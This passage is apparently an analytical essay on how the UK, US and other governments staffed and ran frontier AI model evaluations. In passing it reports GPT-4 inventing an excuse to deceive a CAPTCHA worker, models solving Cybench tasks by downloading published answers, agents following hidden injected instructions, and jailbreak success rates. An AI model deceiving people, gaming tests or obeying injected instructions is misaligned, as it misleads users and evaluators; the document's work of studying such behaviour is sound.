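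Safety engineers could not simply have taken over in 2023, however. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, reviewed the literature, interviewed practitioners and concluded that nobody had yet adequately adapted hazard-analysis tools to AI. An aviation engineer hired by a government the following year would have had to do some of that adapting on the job, just as the safety community's recruits had to work out elicitation. A general-purpose model also has no natural equivalent of the roads and weather a car is approved for. *AI Finds A Way* notes of the CAPTCHA episode that the boundary of the system expands quickly once outside tools and people are available.

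ARC's assumption that nobody would resist the model was also defensible for GPT-4. If a model can't replicate even when nobody opposes it, there is no need to study the defences of the hosting company or the bank. This argument was sound and took little work to test, provided that the testers had elicited the model's best performance. It stops working as models get better at the component tasks of replication, because safety then depends on the defences that ARC left out. A tester could therefore manage without a hazard analysis much more easily in 2023 than in 2025.

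The other criticism is about measurement. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its makers did not intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It argued that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that scheming research should avoid the same mistakes. In the best-known ape study, Herbert Terrace came to think that the chimpanzee Nim had largely imitated his teachers' signs.

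The CAPTCHA story has some of the same weaknesses. It was a single episode, a person had suggested the crucial move, and there was no comparison with runs without that suggestion. But ARC was testing what GPT-4 could do, and one recorded case is enough to show that a model can invent an excuse to fool a worker, whoever suggested hiring one. A psychologist would have wanted the comparison before describing the model's inclinations, because controls are essential for claims that a model tends to do such a thing or would do it unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues were writing mainly about claims of that kind, so their criticism applies less to replication tests than to studies of scheming. It does apply to the Fudan papers, which credited the agents with "self-perception" based on their logs.

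Few other researchers were skilled at measurement either. Barnes complained to Filan that people made strong claims about models using academic datasets in which 20% of the answers seemed wrong. She blamed incentives, since checking a dataset is dull and a researcher gets much of the credit without doing it.

*Lessons from a Chimp* had 12 authors, all of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, including Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist. So by 2025 a government testing body had hired people who knew how to study behaviour with proper controls, and they were criticising the safety community's research. The institute needed a range of skills, and no single community had all of them.

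### Specialists in weapons and hacking

In biology, chemistry and hacking, deciding what to test depended on other specialists from the start. For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI had testers examine whether GPT-4 could help someone develop nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours. They also found that longer answers were more likely to contain errors and that wrong answers often looked persuasive, so someone without training in the subject would probably have missed the errors and overrated the model. Security experts judged that GPT-4 could help write phishing emails but did not improve on existing tools for exploiting security flaws.

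Barnes's team left most of the work on weapons to people with a background in the subject. She worried that they would ask a model a question once, get a poor answer and conclude that it lacked the ability. That would be a mistake in elicitation rather than in the choice of what to test. The British institute combined both kinds of knowledge. It set its expert baselines in biology and chemistry mainly with people who had doctorates, and it had some model-written procedures tried out in a laboratory.

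The safety community's distinctive contribution to deciding what to test was therefore largely limited to autonomy, where it consisted mostly of having the idea first. Within about two years of ARC's report, OpenAI, the British institute, a Chinese university and a software developer had all run replication tests, and none of them seems to have needed a special background. But they all came after ARC, so their success does not show that they would have thought of such tests themselves. Without ARC, someone would probably have proposed one once agents that could run commands and browse the web became common in 2023, but perhaps a year or more later, and perhaps only after an incident.

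The idea was also still unsettled among insiders. By mid-2024, Barnes's team was concentrating on whether models could speed up AI research, but its members disagreed about whether that was a threat model at all. Barnes thought it was a way of deciding how early to take precautions, since faster research might bring on every other danger before anyone was ready. Government staff could have followed and joined that discussion without having worked at an alignment nonprofit.

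A government could also get the idea without hiring the people who had it, because ARC's definition was on its website and its tasks were in a public report. It could pay for advice on anything not written down, as the British taskforce did when it contracted ARC Evals and Trail of Bits.

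## Was the United Kingdom short of skill or of willing recruits?

The British government contracted outside specialists but also wanted its own staff to test models. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, started as chair of its taskforce in June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had three years of experience in the field and had paused his doctorate in April to join. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced in its first progress report, on 7 September, that it had built a research team and planned to make it about ten times larger.

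Hogarth's progress reports show in unusual detail how a government put together a team of testers. Each of the first four also invited readers to apply for jobs, so the reports probably overstate how good the existing team was.

### Years of experience

Hogarth judged his progress by the total number of years his researchers had worked on frontier AI. He called this total the organisation's core key performance indicator in *AI Safety Institute* (2024).

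| Date | Years of frontier experience | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | 50 | 10 |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 | – |
| Early 2024 | 168 | 23 |
| May 2024 | – | Over 30 |

Hogarth gave the figure of ten researchers in testimony to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). If the columns cover the same people, the average researcher had five years of experience in September and about seven early in 2024.

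The measure reflects a real change, since in June the department had almost nobody who could tell whether a company's account of its safety tests was plausible, and by the autumn it had a team. Hogarth could also report the figure before that team had tested anything. But counting years makes most sense if the work depends on long experience, and another five years in the field add little if a good engineer can learn elicitation in a few weeks.

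Hogarth's reports do not define frontier experience, and much of the experience they counted may have had little to do with testing. The ReAct scaffold had been public for less than a year in September 2023, so hardly anyone had long practice with it. A professor with 15 years in machine learning would have added 15 years to the total, while an engineer who had spent the past year building agents would have added one, even though the engineer might well have been better at getting a model to solve a hacking task. The total also excluded years spent in biology, in computer security or on running large computer systems.

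The total can also rise despite departures. It rose by 18 years between November and January, when two of the senior researchers gave up their posts. If it includes time in government, 23 people would have added almost two years to it every month just by staying.

Hogarth's total may be a poor measure of a tester's skill. Xander Davies, a more recent recruit, is 25 and would have added very little to it, yet he leads an institute team that looks for ways round models' safeguards. The team recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). However, Davies works with experienced colleagues at an established institute, which nobody could have done in June 2023.

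In May 2024, Hogarth said in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the institute's own agents ranked among the top three on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants. The report gives no total for years of experience, but the ranking is better evidence of skill at elicitation because it compares the team's work with other people's. It does not show whether the agents' builders came from the safety community, or whether they had learned the skill before they joined.

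Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, disputed the starting figure at the Lords hearing. He said that Hogarth's talk of a lack of expertise in government left him "a little annoyed", because he worked at the frontier himself and had been advising the government for seven years. The count of one researcher covered only the department's full-time staff, so it left out advisers like Lawrence, as well as the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, which already worked with the security services. The department did need staff, because part-time advisers cannot spend weeks testing a model. But the British state started with more machine learning expertise than one researcher.

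### Where the recruits and partners came from

The Frontier AI Taskforce named five places where its early researchers had worked. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety are nonprofits concerned with catastrophic risk, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI is an academic group in Berkeley with similar concerns. The other two, Microsoft and DeepMind, employ some safety researchers and many other people. The list shows that the safety community was well represented, but not its share of the team, because the taskforce did not say how many researchers came from each place.

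Half of the senior appointees fit the description of the safety community. David Krueger ran a group at Cambridge that worked on deep learning and alignment, Jade Leung had led OpenAI's work on how society should govern very advanced AI, and Geoffrey Irving had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. The other half were Yarin Gal, who headed a machine-learning group at Oxford; Rumman Chowdhury, who had led a team on machine-learning ethics at Twitter; and Chris Summerfield, the neuroscientist who later criticised research on scheming.

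The government does not seem to have chosen these six for a rare skill at prompting. Only Chowdhury's official description mentions anything close to it, a large public event where people tried to make models misbehave. She was one of the two who had left by February 2024. Leung wrote her doctoral thesis on AI governance, but according to Perrigo's profile in TIME, she took charge of designing and overseeing the institute's tests as its chief technology officer. She became the institute's vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). These were leadership jobs, however, and the researchers who ran the tests day to day may have had more practice with models.

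Outside partners supplied much of the specialist knowledge. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed 11 of them in its second progress report, on 30 October 2023. Four belonged to the AI safety community: ARC Evals, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. The other seven included Trail of Bits, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and the British AI companies Faculty and Advai. By February 2024 there were more than 20 partners. The new ones included Pattern Labs, which works on the security of AI models, and FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for biology.

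Apollo helped the taskforce understand how people might lose control of AI systems, and Trail of Bits studied hacking. The government thus went to the safety community for the subject on which that community had the most distinctive ideas, and to other organisations for other subjects. Through ARC Evals, the government also got help from people who had tested GPT-4 for autonomy, without employing them. This weakens the case that it had to recruit from the safety community, unless its own staff needed that background to judge their partners' work.

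In its advertisements, the taskforce asked for technical skills rather than a career in safety. In autumn 2023, it wanted a senior research engineer with excellent knowledge of "training, fine-tuning, scaffolding, prompting, deploying, and/or evaluating" current models, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. The "and/or" meant that someone who had only deployed models for a business could apply. In a second advertisement, for a senior software engineer, the taskforce asked for general experience of building large and secure systems. In an advertisement that closed in August 2024, the AI Safety Institute accepted experience from industry, open-source groups or academia, and looked for people willing to learn what they didn't know.

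Other parts of the process favoured people who already cared about AI risk. When Hogarth announced his appointment on Twitter, he shared a form for AI specialists and safety researchers who wanted to work for the taskforce, according to The Independent's *Tech investor Ian Hogarth to chair Government's AI taskforce*. The advertisement for a research engineer sought people who cared deeply about the long-term implications of their work. In 2024 the institute asked applicants which technical projects the government most needed to start in the next few months to advance AI safety. That question was easier for someone who already read alignment papers than for an engineer at a bank. The team's make-up therefore partly reflects where the government looked and what it asked.

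### Pay and mission

Hogarth's own explanation was that the people he wanted did not want to come. In October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce called persuading leading AI researchers to join the government its "hardest challenge". Their pay had risen sharply, and the top AI companies' prestige and opportunities to learn were also hard to match. The taskforce said that it could not compete on pay but could on mission, because it was building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

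The gap in pay between the institute and private employers was very large. The institute advertised salaries of £85,000 to £135,000 at its launch, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. Normal pay bands were not that high, so the government added allowances. The person in charge of analysing safeguards, for example, would get a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) reported that world-leading researchers in machine learning could earn several million dollars a year. Hogarth told the Lords that private employers were offering his candidates ten times as much as he could, which would be £1.35 million for the top advertised salary.

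The main obstacle was how much the government could pay each researcher, not the size of the budget. Fifty researchers on £135,000 each would cost £6.75 million a year before pensions and computing. Over five years, that would come to about a third of the taskforce's £100 million. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, remarked that £100 million buys quite a lot of researchers.

High pay at the laboratories shows that people who can build frontier models are scarce. That scarcity limits a government's testing only if testers need the same skills as builders. Hogarth argued that they did, at least in part. He told the Lords that assessing a model's risk to cybersecurity requires expertise in fine-tuning models and extending what they can do. But many engineers at AI companies have fine-tuned models and have no connection to AI safety.

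Hogarth's difficulty was also in recruiting *leading* researchers. For an ordinary machine-learning engineer in Britain, £135,000 was a good salary, and many would probably have taken the job without much sacrifice. If competent engineers were enough, the government made its shortage worse by looking for some of the most expensive people in the world. It had a reason to do so, because one famous professor added more to its measure of experience than several young engineers.

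At times Hogarth described recruitment as easy. He told TIME that neither the budget nor competition from big technology companies had been a barrier, because a community of researchers had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. In a report published the same day, he called his recruits some of the hardest people in the world to hire. Both statements can be true if they describe different people. Researchers who already worried about AI may have needed only an offer, while those who did not would have been giving up much higher pay for a cause they did not share.

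That would explain why so many early recruits came from the safety community, even if its members were no better at testing than other people with the same technical experience. Leung, for instance, took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI, and told Perrigo the move was worth it because a body that represents the public should make decisions about AI. The slow growth after October 2023 also fits the idea that the most willing people joined first, but this is weak evidence because Hogarth said the institute spent those months consolidating its team.

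Location, as well as pay, kept people away. In 2024 the institute required its research engineers to work from its London office for part of the week, which ruled out many people in California. That May it announced an office in San Francisco to reach talent there. On its careers page, the AI Security Institute also mentions benefits other than pay, such as access to several frontier models before their release, ample computing power and freedom from commercial pressure.

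These attractions were evidently enough for many people. The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff. Those below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000, only £10,000 more than the highest salary the institute advertised at its launch. According to The New York Times, many of its workers gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars. Recruiting remains a challenge, but an organisation that paid so much less than its rivals would have struggled to grow at all if too few people had been able to do the work.

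The evidence therefore points more to a shortage of willing recruits than to a shortage of skill, though it does not rule out the latter. Hogarth's reports do not include the number of applicants who failed the coding tests and technical interviews, which would be the most direct way to tell the two apart. If hundreds of willing engineers had failed, the obstacle would have been skill.

### Trust and access to models

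Recruits may also be useful because of the people they know. No law required AI companies to let the British government test their models, and the companies might have given better access to people they trusted than to strangers.

But the companies promised access before almost all the recruits joined. In May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to let the government test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Sunak announced the agreement in June, when the department still had only one frontier researcher, so the researchers who joined later cannot have been the reason the companies agreed.

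The companies had promised only "early or priority access", and the government had to negotiate what this meant. It first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused, and relations grew strained. It soon became clear that the government could run its planned tests through a chat interface, so it dropped the request, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. Somebody who had worked at a laboratory could probably have warned them against asking, which might have saved time, but a product engineer could have given that warning as well as a safety researcher.

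The two sides eventually agreed that the companies would not keep logs of the government's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves, and that the testers would not type classified information into the models. Irving explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that gives detailed advice on one can do the same for the other. If the companies did not know who was testing their models, a tester's reputation can't have made much difference to an individual test, though it may have helped in the negotiations.

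The lack of weights also limited what the institute could do with its recruits. In January 2025, long after hiring Irving and others from the laboratories, it still lacked both the equipment and the expertise to look for dangers in the weights of frontier models. Few people outside the companies had that expertise, and recruiting from alignment nonprofits would not have added much, because those nonprofits seldom had the weights either.

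Informal support probably helped the taskforce. In October 2023, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had told people they knew to join, and others who had used "their goodwill with company leaders" to promote its work. The government depended on the companies' cooperation, so it might have had a harder time without this support. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the laboratories, which he said is hard to avoid when everything is voluntary. But the people Hogarth thanked were mostly supporters outside the taskforce, and he did not say what their goodwill had achieved. Neither his reports nor the press accounts describe a company giving or refusing access because of who would do the testing.

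Well-known recruits helped to attract others. In July 2023, one candidate told Hogarth and Rajkumar that they might get some good people but would perhaps never get someone like Geoffrey Irving. When Irving joined, Hogarth invited researchers to apply for the chance to work with him, Leung, Gal and Summerfield. Two of those four came from outside the safety community, so that community was not the only source of recruits who could attract others.

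The industry ties that lead companies to trust a tester may also make the public trust that tester less. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI companies and was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his Anthropic stake after taking the job, but the Lords committee still asked him how his conflicts of interest were being managed and suggested that the government publish the details.

### Could a newcomer have been ready in time?

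Even if engineers could learn the skill, the government may not have had time to wait for them. A good engineer with no experience of testing who started work on 7 September 2023, the day of the first progress report, would have had about eight weeks before the taskforce was to present its first results at the Bletchley summit on 1 November. By 5 February 2024, about five months after that start date, the taskforce had begun to test models before their release.

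| Assumed time to learn | Ready on | Before the summit? | Before 5 February? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weeks | 12 October 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Three months | 7 December 2023 | No | Yes |
| Six months | 7 March 2024 | No | No |

All three learning times are assumptions. Five weeks matches Palisade's project on InterCode, and three months matches the security startup's 500 hours, but neither team started from nothing. Six months is a cautious guess. The engineer would have had just under eight weeks to learn the job before the summit and about five months before 5 February, or somewhat less, because testing had already started by then, according to that day's announcement.

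The summit was less demanding than testing models before release. The taskforce had to give ten-minute demonstrations on four subjects: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. A demonstration needs one convincing example of what a model can do, whereas a test before release should also find what the model can do when the first attempts fail. No company's decision to release a model depended on the demonstrations either. If newcomers had given weaker ones, the government would have been somewhat embarrassed.

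The February date mattered more because Hogarth expected a handful of companies to finish training much more capable models in the first half of 2024. An engineer who needed six months would have missed the first tests but been ready for many of the later ones. The government could also have hired before September. If it had taken on ordinary engineers in late June, when Hogarth arrived, even those who needed six months would have been ready by the end of December.

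The calculation also assumes that everyone had to learn alone, from nothing. A few experienced people, on the staff or at a partner such as ARC Evals, could have run the first tests while newcomers worked beside them. The government needed only enough practised testers to start, far fewer than the 23 researchers it had by February. The deadline argument is strong for those first few, because only people who already did the job could have taught them in time.

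The case for hiring experienced people is weaker for the rest of the team, though short contracts still gave the government a reason to prefer them. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute offered its research engineers contracts of 12 to 24 months. Someone who needed six months to learn the work would have spent a quarter to a half of the contract learning it.

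## How did testing go in governments that staffed it differently?

The United States, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the European Union all began testing AI models after Britain did. None of them is quite an example of a government that tested unreleased frontier models soundly and early with few recruits from the safety community. Such an example would suggest that Britain could have managed with fewer too. The United States did the work most like Britain's, but it put the founder of an alignment nonprofit in charge of its tests.

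### The American institute in 2024

In April 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, added five people to its leadership. Most came from outside the AI safety community, but the one responsible for testing, Paul Christiano, was among its best-known members. Christiano, the new head of AI safety, had led OpenAI's language-model alignment team, founded the Alignment Research Center and launched the testing project that became METR. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to "design and conduct tests of frontier AI models". The other four were a lawyer who had run operations at a federal agency, an anthropologist who had managed research programmes for the defence and intelligence services, a political scientist from Stanford and a specialist in international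 AI policy.

About six months later, the American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. Each ran its own tests, and they published a joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both teams tried the model on practice tasks, read the results by hand, adjusted their prompts and environments, and then ran the full set. Both used a simple ReAct agent.

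The British and American institutes differed more in where they got their tasks. The British institute used 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them written privately by its own staff and outside experts in offensive security. The American institute used public benchmarks: Cybench for hacking, LAB-Bench for biology, MLAgentBench for AI development and HarmBench for safeguards. Academics had already decided what these would measure, so the American institute could start sooner, but some of the tasks might have been in the model's training data.

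Adapting the benchmarks still took work. The American team moved Cybench and MLAgentBench to Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and fixed bugs in some of the hacking challenges. In MLAgentBench, where an agent has to improve a machine-learning model, the team dropped four of the 13 tasks because they had little or no starting code. It wrote fuller instructions and gave the agent a way to check the format of its answer. It also made the tool for submitting answers return an error until the agent had used a third of its messages, to keep it working. Thinking of that last elicitation technique takes some experience with agents, though anyone who had read about it could copy it.

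In biology, elicitation changed the result. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on LAB-Bench's 600 questions about DNA and protein sequences. The team then gave it a Python interpreter with standard biology software, read the logs of several trial runs and fixed the errors the agent kept making. After that, Claude did slightly better than the experts, who had also had tools. A tester who had only asked the questions would have reported that Claude was worse than the experts, but the remedy was ordinary software that many biologists use.

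The hacking tests allow a rough comparison with outsiders. Stanford's Cybench paper had reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, and that none of those it solved had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. The American institute ran the same June 2024 release ten times on each task. The model solved 25.3% on average, and once solved a task that had taken people 75 minutes. Some of the improvement may have come from repaired tasks or a different limit on the number of steps, and ten attempts gave the model more chances to solve a hard task. Still, a new government team using a simple agent got better results from the model than the academics had.

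The British institute had been testing for longer, but it still made mistakes and evidently needed the same routine checks as a new team. A change to its infrastructure had caused timeouts in the agent's Python tool, and the name of the target machine was in a system setting instead of the prompt. Correcting both faults after the full run raised the model's performance. In some attempts the agent found the flag but submitted it in the wrong format because the prompt was ambiguous, so staff reviewed those answers and counted them as correct.

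### Two institutes, two verdicts on o1

In December 2024 the institutes tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, which had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Both adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some faults remained after the first full run, so they went back to the practice tasks and then repeated the whole test. The two government teams had handled a problem similar to the one METR faced with o1-preview.

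US AISI and UK AISI got conflicting scores when they tested o1, according to their joint report (2024). The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

| Hacking tests | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| American: Cybench | 45% | 35% |
| British: tasks for a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| British: tasks for a security apprentice | 46% | 46% |

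On the American tasks o1 looked like a clear advance, while on the British ones it matched or trailed an older model. The tasks differed, the samples were small, and a scaffold can suit one model better than another, so the results could differ without either team making a mistake. Because two teams that cooperated closely ranked the same model so differently, a difference between two governments' scores is weak evidence of which one hired better testers.

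The Americans also had help from hacking experts at the institute, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, which few alignment nonprofits could have supplied. These experts read the transcripts and judged how difficult and realistic the tasks were, and what the models' strengths and limits would mean for real attacks. Christiano's background was useful for designing tests of a model, but this part of the work depended on people who knew computer security.

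### From AI safety to AI standards

In 2025 the Trump administration reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it different priorities. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. In September CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It no longer relied only on other people's tasks. Some of the benchmarks were public, but CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

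NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common technique to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. NIST's announcement credits "CAISI's experts" without naming them and quotes the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates".

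An agency under instructions to assess a rival's models has less reason to look for faults in its own set-up when those models score badly. This makes the quality of CAISI's elicitation more important, though it doesn't mean that its figures are wrong. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026 using the ReAct agent built into Inspect, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. Its scores on SWE-bench were lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets. METR's experience with o1-preview shows that using one scaffold for every model, though it seems fair, can put an unfamiliar model at a disadvantage.

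CAISI's other published work suggests a competent team. It applied the method it had used on DeepSeek to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company. It tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on capture-the-flag problems and on whether it could turn a known flaw into a complete working attack. When CAISI reviewed transcripts, it found that some models had solved Cybench tasks by looking up the answers. It found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for OpenAI's o3. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a published solution and submitted the flag from it.

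Christiano was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, so CAISI after 2025 is not an example of a government tester working without the safety community. The turnover was among its directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, was a former Energy Department official who had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research nonprofit, as MeriTalk reported. Fall resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head in July (ANSI, 2026).

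Testing continued under these directors, despite the turnover. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often supplied versions with fewer safeguards or none, and officials from other agencies could take part. The continued testing shows that the director did not need to be a specialist in AI safety, but it does not show that the technical staff could have worked without such specialists.

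Most of those evaluations are not public. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By November the agency had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

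Transformer argues that the British institute has been better than CAISI at finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models list several that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Those documents are some of the only public evidence, but the companies wrote them and may leave out findings that are classified or that a government asked them not to mention.

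The two institutes' resources also differ greatly. Transformer reports that CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, including half of a two-year loan, and that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press counts only CAISI's regular $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. A team a third of the size would probably find fewer vulnerabilities even with equally skilled members. Transformer is not a neutral judge of such institutes either, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has long funded work on AI safety.

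### The joint exercises

Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the EU may be better comparisons, because no well-known alignment researcher ran their tests. Most of what they have published about testing agents comes from joint exercises run by the international network of government institutes. In the first, in autumn 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model whose weights anyone could download. They used both Inspect and Moonshot, Singapore's testing software. NIST says the members documented their methods, debugged code together and discussed how differences in method had affected the results. A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages.

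The network reported its third exercise, on agents, in July 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that the network was more interested in understanding the problems of method than in the models' results.

| Participant | Part in the third exercise |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the tests for fraud and leaks of private information, ran them in Moonshot and led the analysis |
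| United Kingdom | Led the hacking tests |
| EU AI Office | One of three members that ran the hacking tests |
| South Korea | Ran its own variations on Singapore's tests |
| France | Ran its own variations and contributed a public set of tasks |
| Kenya | Wrote ten new fraud tasks and their tools |
| Japan, Australia, Canada | Joined in the analysis |

Seah and colleagues name Singapore and Britain as the leaders of the exercise, whereas the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) adds Japan. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the AI Office's part. Seah and colleagues list about 70 contributors by name but do not give their earlier careers, so the list doesn't show how many had worked in the safety community.

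Singapore's half of the exercise had 158 tasks, split evenly between fraud and leaks. All but Kenya's ten came from public benchmarks, and staff had to rewrite some that were designed for chatbots. They turned questions about how to do something harmful into instructions to do it, and supplied the tools an agent would need. One benchmark had agents use real websites, which the team replaced with simulated tools. A simple scaffold prompted the model to think step by step, plan before using a tool and reflect on what each tool returned.

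Most of the difficulties arose in the tools and the scoring. Some of the public benchmarks used a second language model to simulate each tool. This was flexible, but the same action could produce different results on different runs, which would have made comparisons between languages unreliable, so the team wrote these tools by hand. The handwritten tools only imitated real services, which kept the tests safe but made them less realistic. Translating the tools into eight languages was also difficult because someone had to decide which parts of a program a programmer in each country would write in the local language.

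The pass rate was meant to measure safety, but it also depended on how competent the agent was. In some tasks, a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. An agent passed if it recognised the trick, but also if it overlooked the instruction. In other tasks, the request was harmless but vague, and an agent that could not use the tools failed even though it had done no harm.

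Scoring the transcripts was also hard. Two language models and human annotators judged each one, and the exercise measured how often they disagreed. But the annotators could see the models' verdicts while making their own, which may have influenced them and made the measured disagreement too low. One of the two models supported only English, according to its developer, but it had to assess agents working in languages such as Telugu and Kiswahili. The British-led hacking tests also had problems, and the report has separate appendices on bugs in the virtual machines and on the effects of varying the prompt.

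Few of these problems required knowledge of alignment. Someone with a background in survey design would have worried about showing annotators the verdicts, and the translation needed fluent speakers who could program. The network also improved with practice. It used one judge in the second exercise and two in the third, when it also asked annotators for more detailed observations. The exercises are therefore decent evidence that governments with varied staff could learn to run agent tests together. They are weaker evidence about elicitation, because Singapore's tests measured whether agents behaved safely rather than the most they could do.

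### Borrowed and bought expertise

Governments also drew on experts without hiring them. In the February 2025 exercise, Australia used researchers from Data61, the data-science arm of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). CAISI borrowed hackers from other federal agencies and built tests with universities. In Europe, the AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models on its behalf, so the AI Office can use evaluators it does not employ.

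The British institute also drew on security companies, including its partners Trail of Bits and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular). Outside experts from offensive security wrote some of the British hacking tasks. Security firms can supply people who know how break-ins happen, expertise that Barnes's team at METR lacked. The success of the startup in Palisade's competitions suggests that such people can also become good at getting results out of models.

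Contracting has drawbacks, though. A government that buys a test needs someone on staff who can tell whether the contractor drew out the model's full capabilities. Many evaluation firms also work for the developers they assess, and the Associated Press notes that developers can limit the firms' access and do without their evaluations. A firm under contract to a government would face less of this pressure, but it would still need the developer's permission, or a legal power, to test an unreleased model.

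### How far the comparison goes

| Body | Who led the technical work | Earliest frontier test in these records | Tasks and scaffolds | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety researchers and academics, with outside partners | By February 2024, before release | Own and public tasks, own agents | Joint reports, methods, trends |
| United States, 2024 | Christiano, with security experts from other agencies for o1 | October 2024, before release | Public tasks with repairs, simple agent in Inspect | Reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 |
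| CAISI, from 2025 | Christiano still head of AI safety in July 2026, most testers unnamed | Continued the institute's work | Public tasks and some built with partners, Inspect's agent | Mainly reports on Chinese models, until June 2026 |
| Singapore | Names given, earlier careers not | Autumn 2024, public model | Adapted public tasks, own simple agent | Joint reports |
| Japan | Names given, earlier careers not | By February 2025, joint exercise | Shared tasks | Joint reports |
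| South Korea | Names given, earlier careers not | By February 2025, joint exercise | Shared tasks, own variations | Joint reports |
| EU AI Office | Names given, earlier careers not | By February 2025, joint exercise | Shared hacking tests | Joint reports |

Two governments tested unreleased models and described how they did it, and both had safety researchers in senior technical posts. Governments that may have staffed testing differently mainly published tests of models that were already on the market or free to download. The comparison therefore lacks the most informative case, a government that tested an unreleased frontier model early without help from the safety community. The lack of such a case is consistent with the deadline reading of "required" but is only weak evidence for it, because no government seems to have tried to test without that help.

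Staffing was only one of many differences between these governments. The British institute had several times as much money as CAISI. The United States and Britain had agreements with the leading laboratories. The EU has legal powers over the companies, while the American and British testers rely on cooperation. Any of these differences could explain why one government tested more models than another or published more about them.

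Starting later was an advantage too. By October 2024 the American institute could run its tests in Inspect, take its hacking tasks from Cybench and copy an idea for a file-editing tool from Princeton's SWE-agent. The British taskforce had none of these when it prepared for the Bletchley summit. Cybench and SWE-agent came from universities with no particular tie to alignment. This is some evidence that a late starter could have relied on academics for much of what it needed, although Inspect came from an institute that safety researchers had helped to set up.

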